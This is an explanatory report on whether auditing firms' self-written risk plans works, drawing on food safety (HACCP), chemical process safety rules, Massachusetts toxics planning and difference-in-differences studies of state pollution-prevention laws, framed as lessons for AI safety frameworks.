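# Does auditing firms' own risk plans work? Evidence from food safety, chemical safety and pollution prevention, and what it implies for AI safety frameworks

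## What management-based regulation is and what an audit of a plan checks

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyze its own risks, write a plan for reducing them and, usually, follow that plan. Inspectors or auditors then check the firm against its plan. Governments regulate meat plants, chemical sites and factories that use toxic substances this way. This raises the question of whether an audit makes anyone safer when the firm wrote the plan it is audited against.

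AI developers now write safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Lawmakers have begun to write rules for auditing these frameworks. Food and chemical regulators have used a similar arrangement since the 1990s, and researchers have measured some of its effects.

### Planning, acting and output

The term "management-based regulation" comes from Coglianese and Lazer. Their paper *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) divides a firm's work into planning, acting and producing outputs, which include illness, pollution and accidents as well as goods for sale. Technology-based regulation intervenes at the acting stage by prescribing equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage by setting a result the firm must reach and letting the firm choose how to reach it. Management-based regulation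 intervenes at the planning stage.

Three kinds of law could limit Salmonella on raw chicken. A technology-based law might require every plant to chill carcasses to a set temperature within a set number of hours. A performance-based law would cap the share of samples that test positive and let each plant choose how to meet the cap. A management-based law would require each plant to work out where on its own line Salmonella could get in or multiply, decide what to do at those places, put both in a written plan, and follow it.

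Real laws mix these types of regulation. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) requires meat and poultry plants to write plans, and it also sets measurable limits for Salmonella and E. coli, which are outcome standards. If contamination falls after such a law takes effect, the mix makes it harder to tell whether the plans or the limits caused the fall.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulators have reason to let firms write their own rules because the other two types of regulation sometimes don't work. A performance standard works only if the government can measure the output cheaply. No laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals, and although tests for bacteria exist, perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. A technology standard works only if firms resemble each other, and food processors differ in their ingredients, equipment and buildings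 even when they make the same product. Where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ, the firm knows more about its own risks than any inspector could. Whether it will use that knowledge for the public's benefit depends on its incentives.

The approach arose independently in Australian workplace safety law, American mine safety law and British railway regulation, and other scholars call it "enforced self-regulation" or "mandated self-regulation". Similar strategies can be voluntary or private. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, classify these by who initiates them and whether firms must take part. For example, Ford required its suppliers to adopt an environmental management system, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a program that rewarded firms for adopting one. Neither counts as regulation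 in this report, which uses the term only for legal duties imposed by a government.

### Food safety plans

For most of the twentieth century, American meat inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that cannot detect bacteria. In 1996 the USDA added a requirement that meat and poultry plants use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a planning method that food regulators around the world have adopted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar requirements for fish and juice processors.

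The meat and poultry rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996). The following example shows how a plant that cooks, slices and packs roast beef would work under the rule.

1. Hazard analysis. The plant draws a flow chart of its process and lists the hazards that are "reasonably likely to occur", which means those that a prudent plant would control because they have happened before or reasonably could. Bacteria, drug residues, parasites and foreign objects all count.
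2. Critical control points. The plant finds the steps at which it can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. The oven is an obvious one.
3. Critical limits. For each of those points the plant sets a minimum or maximum value, such as the lowest core temperature at which beef may leave the oven. It picks the value itself, but the value must be designed to meet any standard that the USDA has set.
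4. Monitoring. The plan states how staff will measure the temperature and how often.
5. Corrective action. If a batch falls short, staff must find and remove the cause, bring the oven back under control, take steps against a repeat and keep unsafe beef off the market. If something goes wrong that the plan did not foresee, the plant must hold the product, decide whether it is fit to sell and have a trained person reconsider the plan.
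6. Verification. The plant calibrates its thermometers, watches staff take measurements and reviews the records.
7. Records. Staff write down the actual values at the time they take them, and sign or initial each entry. Before the beef ships, the plant goes through the records for that lot.

The plant must also validate the plan at the outset by repeatedly testing whether its control points and limits work as intended. It must reassess the plan at least once a year and whenever a change in ingredients, equipment or staff could affect the hazards. A responsible official signs the plan, which commits the plant to carrying it out. If the plant fails to do so, the government may treat its products as adulterated.

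American plants can start using their HACCP plans without government approval. Regulators review the plans afterwards, according to Coglianese and Lazer, while Canada requires fish processors to get approval in advance. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money, because the FDA had too few staff to approve plans one by one.

### Chemical process safety

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and told two agencies to write rules to prevent chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its process safety management rule (PSM) in 1992. EPA, which protects people and the environment outside the plant, issued its risk management program rule (RMP) in 1996. According to Coglianese and Lazer, PSM covered more than 25,000 sites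 and RMP more than 15,000.

A site falls under PSM if it holds more than a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of a flammable gas. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the employer's duties. The employer first gathers written information on the chemicals, the process and the equipment. A team then carries out a process hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong. The team may choose among several methods, from a checklist to a fault tree, which works backward from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. At least one member must have experience with the particular process. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations, document how it did so, and have a team update the analysis at least every five years.

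The employer must then write operating procedures for startup, normal running, emergency shutdown and other phases, and certify each year that they are current and accurate. It must train workers in those procedures, with a refresher at least every three years. It must also maintain equipment, manage changes to the process, and begin investigating accidents and near misses within 48 hours.

Finally, at least every three years, the employer must certify that it has checked its own compliance, to verify that its procedures "are adequate and are being followed". The only stated qualification is that at least one auditor must know the process. The employer must write a report, document a response to each finding and keep the two most recent reports. The rule's paragraph on audits does not require the employer to send them to OSHA.

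RMP sorts processes into three levels. Program 1 is for processes whose worst-case release would not reach the public and which have had no accident with serious off-site effects in the past five years. It requires little beyond documentation and coordination with emergency services. Program 3, the strictest, includes processes that fall under PSM and do not qualify for Program 1. Its prevention duties are almost identical to OSHA's, as EPA explains in *Does compliance under OSHA's PSM demonstrate compliance with the risk management program?*. They include *Compliance audits*, which the Code of Federal Regulations describes in nearly the same words as the OSHA version.

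RMP's written requirements go further than PSM's, however. The firm must assess how far a release could spread, prepare an emergency response and submit its risk management plan to the government. A section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Audits* then requires the responsible agency to review submitted plans periodically for adequacy and demand revisions where necessary. This review covers the document the firm filed and is separate from a site inspection.

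### Pollution-prevention planning in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires much less. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the law to a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in Woburn, which many residents blamed on toxic contamination. By the late 1980s an activist group, the Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group, looked strong enough to win a law that would ban or phase out many toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated to avoid the bans, and the legislature unanimously passed the compromise.

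Under the act, a firm that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace how they move through its facility, write a plan for using less of them and report on its planning to the state. A state-authorized planner must certify that the plan meets the legal criteria. The firm does not have to carry out the plan or meet any reduction target. Neighbors and journalists cannot press the firm to follow the plan, because the law treats it as confidential business property.

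So the act requires firms to produce a plan (a planning mandate) but not to carry it out (an implementation mandate). HACCP, PSM and RMP require both. The act's drafters expected that firms required to look for savings in their use of chemicals would find some and want to make them.

The act is also vague about what a good plan contains. State regulations require a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate options, while EPA's chemical rule lists eight topics that operating procedures must address. Checking that a plan covers eight topics is easier for an auditor than judging good faith, but a longer list leaves the firm less freedom to fit the plan to its site. By 2006, Coglianese and Nash had counted 14 states with laws similar to the act.

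### Four questions for a checker

An auditor can check four things about a firm's plan: whether it exists, whether it is adequate (meaning that it would control the hazards if staff followed it), whether staff follow it, and whether harm fell. People use "audit" and "compliance" for all four, so knowing that a plant passed its audit may tell us very little unless we also know what the auditor checked.

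The roast beef plant has a signed, recently dated plan on file that makes the oven the only critical control point. Staff take the core temperature of every batch, write it down at once and put undercooked beef back in. An adherence audit, which compares what staff do with what the plan requires, finds nothing wrong. But the beef then goes to a slicer contaminated with Listeria, a dangerous bacterium that grows even in the cold, and the plan does not mention the slicer. An adequacy review, which checks whether the plan would control the hazards, should catch the omission. If nobody conducts one, the plant passes its audit and customers still get sick.

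Now suppose that the plan does cover the slicer and sets an adequate cleaning schedule, but the night shift skips the cleaning and fills in the log anyway. This is paper compliance, where the firm has the documents but not the practices they describe. An auditor who reads only the log will miss it. The plant may also go a year without making anyone ill because no Listeria happened to get in, so a count of illnesses would make it look better than it is.

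The USDA's rule gives five grounds on which the government may find a HACCP system inadequate. One is that the plan does not meet the rule's requirements, which covers whether a plan exists and part of whether it is adequate. Three concern adherence: staff do not perform the tasks in the plan, the plant fails to take corrective action, or it does not keep the required records. The last is that the plant produces or ships adulterated product, which comes closest to harm, although the product may not have made anyone ill.

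The plant has to validate that its plan controls the hazards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government verifies the plan's adequacy by determining that it meets the requirements of this rule and other applicable ones. The two checks overlap, since the rule requires a proper hazard analysis and sensible limits. But a reviewer who only checks the plan against the list of required contents could approve the plan that left out the slicer. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to know how roast beef becomes contaminated.

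The table sets out how each law answers the questions, once a plan exists.

| | HACCP (meat and poultry) | PSM | RMP (Program 3) | Massachusetts act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether the plan is adequate? | The plant; USDA staff against the rule | The employer, every three years | The firm, every three years; the agency reviews submitted plans | A state-authorized planner, against the legal criteria |
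| Who checks whether the firm follows it? | The plant; USDA inspectors | The employer; OSHA inspectors | The firm; EPA or state inspectors | Nobody, as the firm has no duty to follow it |
| Is there a limit on harm itself? | Limits for Salmonella and E. coli | No | No | No |

### Who does the checking

The USDA keeps inspectors at meat plants continuously, while the FDA visited fish processors about once a year when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are checking. In one visit they can confirm that a plant has bought a refrigerator, but not that staff routinely keep work surfaces clean, since staff may clean only when someone is watching.

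Coglianese and Lazer observe that the USDA's on-site staff could evaluate whether a plant was carrying out its plan but not whether the plan was well designed. They cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The inspectors' job had been to look at carcasses, and now they had to judge a microbiological argument.

The firm can check itself, as under PSM. It knows the process best and has access to the whole site, but it also has the most to lose from honestly reporting a problem that is expensive to fix.

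A third-party auditor can also check the plan. This is a private auditor, usually one whom the firm chooses and pays. Third-party auditors can specialize in one kind of facility, and they save the government money. Coglianese and Lazer expect them to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors, because they want to keep their clients. The regulator then has to oversee both the firm and its auditor.

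EPA has changed its policy on hired auditors for chemical sites under nearly every administration. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, the agency replaced self-audits with third-party audits in some circumstances in 2017. It rescinded or modified many of the 2017 changes in 2019, before most of them had taken effect, and reinstated many in 2024. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), as of June 2026, firms have until May 10, 2027 to comply with the section on *Third-party audits*.

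EPA's February 2026 proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), could remove the third-party audit duty for some or all sites. *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (National Law Review, 2026) describes two options in the proposal. One would drop the duty entirely. The other would keep it only for sites with two reportable accidents in five years, and end it after ten years. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

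### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of these laws come in several designs, and they support different conclusions.

The most informative about cause and effect is a panel comparison. Researchers follow the same plants over several years, some under the law and some not, and usually analyze them by difference-in-differences. Suppose that plants in states with a planning law released 120 tons of toxic chemicals a year on average before the law and 90 tons after it. That is a fall of 30 tons, but releases may have been falling everywhere. In states without such a law, the average went from 100 tons to 80. The estimate of the law's effect is the difference between the two changes:

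(90 − 120) − (80 − 100) = −30 + 20 = −10 tons per plant per year.

The method allows for the two groups starting at different levels. It assumes that without the law both would have changed by the same amount, which researchers call parallel trends. They cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups were moving together before the law passed. The assumption may not hold here, because a state that passes a toxics law after a leukemia cluster probably has angry residents and active campaigners, and factories there might have cut their releases anyway. The method also needs accurate data. Plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, the public US database on which such comparisons rely, so a law that only changed how carefully plants measure could appear to have changed how much they release.

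A trend in illness or contamination compares the years before a rule with the years after it. This is often the only evidence researchers have when a rule covers a whole national industry, because no similar plants remain outside it. But the trend combines the rule's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in those years, from refrigeration to how doctors test for infection.

Counts of serious accidents also have this weakness, and because serious accidents are rare, the counts can change a lot by chance. If 10,000 sites each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident every year, they will average ten accidents a year. Even if the danger stays the same and accidents strike independently, the count will be five or lower in about one year in fifteen. A drop to five in the year after a new rule could therefore be chance, even though the rule would appear to have halved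 the danger.

Inspection records can show whether a plan exists, whether it is adequate and whether the firm follows it, depending on what the inspector checked. They provide little evidence about harm. Violations may rise because firms got worse or because inspectors got better at finding them. Inspectors also often choose sites that already worry them, and when they do, the failure rate at those sites does not represent the whole industry.

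Accident investigations and field studies give the most detail about single firms. An investigator studying one explosion can find that the hazard analysis missed a reaction, or that managers knew of the problem and postponed the repair, which no regression on thousands of plants will reveal. But investigators go where something has already gone wrong, not to sites where a similar plan may have prevented an accident, so accident reports cannot show how often plans fail.

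## What theory predicts about firms that must write their own plans

Scholars predicted the effects of management-based regulation before there was much evidence of them. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer asked when a government should choose it and how a firm that cares about its own costs would respond. Two decades earlier, in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, Braithwaite (1982) had proposed a stricter version to control corporate crime. Studies of food, chemical and pollution laws can test the predictions that follow from their arguments.

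### When a planning rule is the best choice

Researching, writing and enforcing rules costs money, so Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of rule depends on what the government can find out cheaply. If all this were free, any type of regulation would work, because officials could design the perfect equipment rule for every factory or tax each unit of harm at the right rate.

A performance standard depends on being able to measure harm cheaply, but the measurement can be indirect. For example, a regulator can enforce a limit on carbon dioxide by calculating emissions from the fuel a plant burns, without putting a detector on the chimney. Measurement is especially hard for catastrophes. As Coglianese points out in *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation*, a regulator can't wait for people to die before measuring how well a firm is doing, because those deaths are what it wants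 to prevent.

A technology standard depends on firms being alike, because a safeguard that suits one plant may be excessive or useless at another. It also depends on firms' technology changing slowly, because otherwise the rule will soon be out of date. Coglianese adds that some disasters come from the way parts of a system interact. A plant might have an approved valve and an approved alarm and still explode because the alarm sounds in a room that is empty at night.

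Where harm is costly to measure and firms differ or change quickly, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for making firms plan. Their argument by elimination gives a reason to avoid the alternatives, but it doesn't establish that planning rules work. They acknowledge that the conditions that make the other types of rule work poorly may also make it hard to recognize good management. A regulator who knows too little about a plant to choose its equipment may also know too little to judge its plan. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, likewise write that management-based regulation works best when the regulator can evaluate firms' plans. They describe regulation as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants an agent to act for it, but the agent knows more, is hard to watch and wants something different.

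### A model of the firm's decision

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. First the firm decides whether to plan, and then it decides whether to carry out the plan. Five quantities matter:

- Cp is the cost of planning, which the firm knows at the start.
- M is the firm's payoff from carrying out the plan, after subtracting the cost of doing so. The firm learns M only by planning.
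- E(M) is the payoff the firm expects before it has planned.
- P1 is the expected penalty for having no plan.
- P2 is the expected penalty for having a plan and not carrying it out.

An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government catches the firm and imposes the fine. A $1 million fine with a one-in-twenty chance of being imposed is an expected penalty of $50,000.

A firm that has already planned will carry out the plan if M > −P2, that is, if any loss from acting is smaller than the penalty for not acting. It will plan in the first place if E(M) − Cp > −P1.

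Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million, and a 90% chance that it will uncover nothing worth doing. Then

E(M) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

If planning costs $50,000, the firm expects to come out $50,000 ahead, so it will plan without any law.

Now suppose the government can make the firm fix whatever it finds. The firm thinks there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a hazard that harms only the public and would cost $2 million to fix. Then

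E(M) = 0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000.

The firm now expects to lose $150,000, including the cost of planning, so it would rather not look. The threat of enforcement has stopped it from finding either the hazard or the saving.

To reverse this, P1 must exceed $150,000. If the government has a one-in-ten chance of catching a firm without a plan, the fine must exceed $1.5 million.

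The example assumes the government can force the firm to spend the $2 million, which requires a P2 of more than $2 million. If P2 were only $300,000, the firm would pay the penalty and leave the hazard in place. E(M) would then be $100,000 − $30,000 = $70,000, which is more than the cost of planning. The firm would write a plan even without the threat of P1, but the public would still face the hazard.

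The firm could also find the hazard and leave it out of the plan. If it is sure that nobody else will notice, it avoids P1, P2 and the $2 million repair, so raising the penalties makes no difference. If an inspector has a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the firm risks having to make the repair anyway and pay a fine for the omission. Concealment is then unprofitable only if 0.1 × ($2 million + fine) exceeds $2 million, which requires a fine of more than $18 million. These figures ignore conscience, whistleblowers and damage to the firm's reputation, which all make concealment less attractive. Still, a regulator that only checks whether a plan exists can get firms to write one, but it needs a good chance of finding what they left out to get an honest one.

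### Four scenarios

Coglianese and Lazer use the model to work out which duties a law must impose. The table gives their four scenarios. "Pays" means profitable for the firm before any penalty.

| Scenario | Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | Duty needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, E(M) > Cp | Yes, M > 0 | None | The European Eco-Management and Audit Scheme, which is voluntary |
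| B | No, E(M) < Cp | Yes, M > 0 | To plan | Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act |
| C | Yes, E(M) > Cp | No, M < 0 | To carry out the plan | Firms that look for savings voluntarily and find only costly improvements |
| D | No, E(M) < Cp | No, M < 0 | Both | HACCP |

In Scenario A, firms look for waste because pollution is often a sign of an inefficient process. Many firms have followed the European guidelines voluntarily, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that some may do so only for publicity.

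In Scenario B, planning might cost $150,000 while E(M) is $100,000. The firm won't plan on its own, but if the law makes it plan and it finds a $1 million saving, it will take the saving without further pressure. This is the theory behind the Massachusetts act, and most plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had planned. The regulator's job is fairly easy. It may only need to check that the firm hired trained people and studied the problem, and it can even act as a free consultant.

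But in this example the average firm loses $50,000 by planning. The law is worthwhile only if the public gains more than that, or if firms had underestimated what they would find. Coglianese and Lazer mention that firms might underestimate this because managers have limited attention and may settle for a process that is good enough. If planning laws work by getting managers to look at things they had overlooked, the first plan should produce the largest gains, since later plans will find less that is new.

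A law that only required firms to carry out the plans they make voluntarily would probably fail, although Scenario C seems to call for one. As the worked example shows, firms would stop planning or hide the improvements they didn't want to pay for. The government would therefore have to regulate planning as well, if only to make it visible.

Coglianese and Lazer think Scenario D is probably the most common. Food poisoning is hard to trace to a particular plant, so the plant bears only part of the cost of making people ill. The chemical rules, PSM and RMP, also impose both duties. An explosion is expensive for the company that causes it, but Coglianese argues that the company's own losses and lawsuits may add up to less than the public loses, and that firms may underestimate the risk of very rare events.

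Scenario D requires the most of the regulator, who has to judge both the plan and whether the firm follows it. If the regulator can't judge the plan, firms will write plans that are cheap for them and follow those. If it can judge only the plan, firms may write good plans and not follow them. A law of this kind therefore needs both an adequacy review and an adherence audit.

### Enforced self-regulation

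Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies. He thought that governments would never be able to afford enough inspectors, and that it was naive to trust companies to regulate themselves voluntarily. He proposed the following system:

1. The government compels each company to write rules that fit its own circumstances.
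2. A regulatory agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first.
3. The company sets up an independent internal group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough, and they inspect companies too small to afford one.
4. If management overrules the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who fails to do so commits a crime.
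5. The government can prosecute the company for breaking its own rules.

The American food and chemical rules are weaker than Braithwaite's version. Meat plants, for example, don't need approval before they start using their plans. If these rules work badly, his stricter version might still work.

Part of his case is that companies can inspect themselves more often and more thoroughly than governments can. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45% of its members. The following year the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5% of the dealers who didn't belong to the association. At one drug company's Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance.

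Internal inspectors can also do things that government inspectors can't. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would treat a reading of 80% strength as a mistake and record the drug as full strength, so he periodically slipped weak samples into the tests to see whether staff would report them. But these examples come from companies that already wanted to catch mistakes, so we can learn little from them about how a reluctant company's inspectors would behave.

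Braithwaite also expected companies' own rules to be better than laws that cover every company, which tend to become either very complicated or very vague. Many countries' accounting laws require "true and fair" accounts, for example, and a company accused of breaking such a law can easily find an expert to defend its methods. If the company had to write its own detailed accounting rules, prosecutors would only have to check whether it had followed them. Companies could also change their rules quickly when someone discovered a new hazard, and managers would be more committed to rules they had written themselves.

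He also borrows an argument from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Suppose a stricter pollution limit would cost a new plant $1 million to meet and an old plant $3 million, and the expected penalty for breaking it is $2 million. The new plant will comply and pollute less, but the old plant will stop complying and risk the penalty, so total pollution may rise. With separate rules, the agency could demand more from the new plant while the old one kept complying.

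The system would need internal inspectors to write candid reports. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality assurance units. Companies argued that if the agency could read the units' findings, the units would start writing for the public instead of telling managers what was wrong. The agency agreed not to ask for the findings routinely. Braithwaite proposed a compromise in which internal reports would stay secret as long as management acted on them. The regulator would hear about a violation only if management refused to correct it or discipline those responsible, though it could still prosecute any violation its own inspectors found.

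### Objections to enforced self-regulation

Companies might write rules that let them evade the spirit of the law, and Braithwaite admits that he has no satisfactory answer. Company lawyers would spend more time on the wording than any official could, and some loopholes would get through. He replies that companies evade ordinary laws too, and he suspects that simple rules written for one company would be no easier to evade than complex rules written for everyone. He says only evidence can settle the question.

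The agency would also have to approve thousands of sets of rules. Braithwaite expects each set to be quick to review, because it covers one company and sets no precedent for others. American coal mines already submitted plans for roof supports, ventilation and dust control, and officials told him that most approvals took a couple of person-days, though an unusual plan could take thirty. About 90% of the dust control plans were agency questionnaires that the company filled in. Questionnaires make approval quicker, but they weaken the case for letting each firm write its own plan, because most of these mines weren't writing much that was specific to them.

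Companies might also find it easier to win over regulators when they negotiate one site at a time. National campaigners will fight a weak national standard, but they may not notice a weak permit for one factory. Braithwaite answers that local people have more reason to care about a local plan, and that miners' protests had made the agency withdraw its approval of some roof plans. He would still keep some limits national and non-negotiable, such as the maximum level of coal dust in a mine.

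The economist Thomas Schelling argued that managers often can't get their own staff to follow instructions unless the government backs them. Companies struggle to make workers wear helmets, for example, until they can say that the law requires it. Braithwaite thinks this is a problem only for voluntary self-regulation, because under his system the company's rules would have the force of law.

Braithwaite points out that courts had already enforced rules written by private companies, in response to the concern that they might refuse. After a roof fall killed a miner, a mine official was sentenced to sixty days in prison for not following an approved roof plan. A federal appeals court also upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from specifications it had submitted to EPA, even though the company argued that its cars still met the federal emission limits. The court in effect treated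 following the specifications as a duty separate from meeting the limits.

He also answers the remaining objections. Companies would face delays and paperwork, but he argues that responsible ones already write internal rules and would save money by following one rulebook instead of two. Different rules for different companies might make the law seem arbitrary, so agencies would have to insist on common minimum standards, and more convictions would strengthen the law's moral force. Companies might gain too much power over their employees, but they already discipline staff under their own policies, and his system would let an elected government veto those policies.

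### Predictions to test

These arguments lead to four predictions about what happens when firms write their own plans.

1. Firms will leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find, especially those that are expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer point out that this undermines a main reason for using such rules. The firm's special knowledge is most valuable for hidden hazards, which are also the easiest to keep hidden. An omission requires no false records, so an adherence audit won't detect it. If the prediction is right, expert reviewers and accident investigators should find serious hazards missing from plans, including some that the firm knew about.

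2. Laws that require only planning will work where prevention pays for itself. Firms will carry out the parts of their plans that save money and ignore the rest. Such laws might reduce waste of an expensive chemical, but they should do little about a hazard that costs the firm money to control and mostly threatens other people.

3. Regulators will struggle to enforce vague criteria, and detailed criteria will take away the flexibility that justified the approach. Under vague criteria, inspectors will disagree about what counts as a violation, and those who are too close to a firm can interpret the ambiguity in its favor. Under detailed criteria, firms will write similar plans even where their risks differ. The FDA tries to avoid both problems with a non-binding guide for fish processors, which describes plans it would probably accept and allows alternatives that are equally safe. Firms may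 treat the guide as binding anyway. Braithwaite is more optimistic, because he thinks a rule written for one company can be both specific and suited to it. But someone at the agency still has to decide whether that company's rule is strict enough.

4. Auditors whom firms choose and pay will be more lenient than government inspectors, because they want to keep their clients. When something goes wrong, the regulator has to work out whether the firm broke the rules and whether the auditor should have noticed. Voluntary audits may still be useful, because firms that volunteer probably have less to hide and inspectors can concentrate on the others. That difference between volunteers and other firms also makes simple comparisons of pass rates misleading. A better test would compare what auditors report about similar sites when the firm pays them and when someone else does.

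## Comparisons of plants in states with and without pollution-prevention planning laws

The Massachusetts toxics act and similar state laws require firms to make plans but not to carry them out, so researchers can use these laws to test the effect of planning alone. The laws are also easier to evaluate than food or chemical safety rules, because only some states passed them, while plants across the country had to report their releases to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

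### Bennear's comparison of 31,000 plants

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to test whether plants under these laws changed more than the others. Her three outcomes were the pounds of toxic chemicals a plant released, whether it practiced source reduction, and how many chemicals it reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). Source reduction means creating less pollution, for example by switching to a different solvent, instead of capturing or treating it afterwards.

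Plants under planning laws cut their releases by more pounds than other plants and were more likely to engage in source reduction. The two results together are more convincing than either alone, because plants could have lowered their reported releases by changing how they estimated them, or reported more source reduction by relabeling routine maintenance as pollution prevention.

The third outcome matters because a plant reports a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a threshold quantity. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and its releases fall in proportion, it will still release about 3,770 pounds. But it will no longer have to report the solvent, so its reported releases will fall by 4,000 pounds while its real releases fall by about 230. Bennear's abstract gives results for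 the first two outcomes but not the third. If the laws led plants to report fewer chemicals, part of the measured reduction could have come from plants' use of some chemicals falling below the threshold.

Coglianese and Nash, citing a book chapter in which Bennear presented her research, report that plants under the laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants, but they don't say over what period. Plants in a later study of TRI data released an average of about 197,000 pounds a year. If the 60,000 pounds is a yearly figure for the average plant, the effect would be around 30% of that average. This comparison is rough because the later study covered different plants. Releases also vary enormously from plant to plant, so a few very large plants could account for much of an average measured in pounds.

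In a review of *Leveraging the Private Sector*, the book that contains the chapter, Speir (2007) wrote that states with planning laws already had lower releases before the laws took effect. He thought this undermined any claim that the laws caused the decline.

A lower starting point doesn't by itself undermine Bennear's result, because she compared changes in releases, and Speir doesn't report that releases in the planning states were already falling faster before the laws passed. But different starting points make the result depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose average releases fall from 100 tons to 70 in planning states and from 150 tons to 110 elsewhere. Plants in the planning states have cut 10 fewer tons but a larger share of their releases, 30% compared with about 27%, so the law looks harmful in tons and slightly helpful in percentages. Bennear found that plants under planning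 laws cut more pounds, which is harder to do from a lower starting point. The lower starting point that worried Speir therefore probably makes Bennear's result a little stronger.

The more serious worry is that something else about these states caused the difference. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) gives an example of this problem from the Clean Air Act. EPA put stricter rules on counties that failed its air quality standard for sulfur dioxide, and sulfur dioxide then fell faster in those counties than in others. When the economist Michael Greenstone controlled for other differences between the counties, the remaining effect was small and generally not statistically significant.

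### Advice, grants, fees and penalties

Many states were also doing other things to prevent pollution in these years, and some of those programs might explain part of Bennear's result. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied six kinds:

- technical assistance, such as hotlines and on-site advice
- educational outreach, such as seminars
- grants
- awards
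- filing fees tied to TRI reports
- penalties for failing to report

None of these is a duty to plan, and Bui and Kapon didn't analyze planning duties separately.

The study followed 6,486 manufacturing plants that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory every year from 1988 to 2003. States adopted programs at different times, so the study could compare changes in releases after adoption with changes at plants elsewhere in the same years. It concludes that a state program cut the average plant's releases by 11% to 15%. Its main estimates are 11% for all releases and 18% for releases that the Clean Air Act didn't cover. The 11% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 17%, so the effect could be quite small.

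Timing is also a problem, because TRI data begin in 1988, when many states already had programs. By May 1991, 48 states had one. Only 8% of the yearly observations in the sample predate the program in the plant's state, and the share is under 3% in states that adopted before 1990. Yet those are the states where Bui and Kapon found a clear effect, a 28% fall in all releases. For states that adopted after 1990, they estimate a fall of about 9%, but so imprecisely that the true effect could be a large fall or a large rise.

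Bui and Kapon tried to rule out coincidence by pretending that each state had adopted its program one to four years earlier. The false dates had no significant effect, which is consistent with the programs having a real one. But about 61% of the plants were in states that adopted in 1989 or earlier. Moving the date back for those plants leaves no data from before the false date, so they can contribute almost nothing to the test. The test mostly checks the later adopters, which showed no clear effect even with the real dates.

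The results by type of program are more informative. The table shows the estimated change in reported releases. Estimates in parentheses are not statistically significant. Bui and Kapon left out awards because too few plants were in states that gave them.

| Program | All releases | Releases not covered by the Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | (−2%) | −20% |
| Educational outreach | (0%) | (+10%) |
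| Grants | (−6%) | (+7%) |
| Filing fees | +22% | (+6%) |
| Penalties for not reporting | −23% | (−13%) |

Technical assistance worked for chemicals that had no formal rules. This makes sense if plants had already found ways to cut the chemicals the Clean Air Act forced them to control, but still had something to learn about cutting the others.

By contrast, almost all of the effect of fees and penalties came from chemicals covered by the Act, which Bui and Kapon think regulators can monitor more easily. Plants may respond to scrutiny only where they expect someone can check their numbers. Reported releases rose under filing fees, probably because reporting became more complete, since a factory has no obvious reason to pollute more because it pays a fee. But penalties also increase scrutiny, and reported releases fell under them. Bui and Kapon's explanation doesn't fully account for this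 difference.

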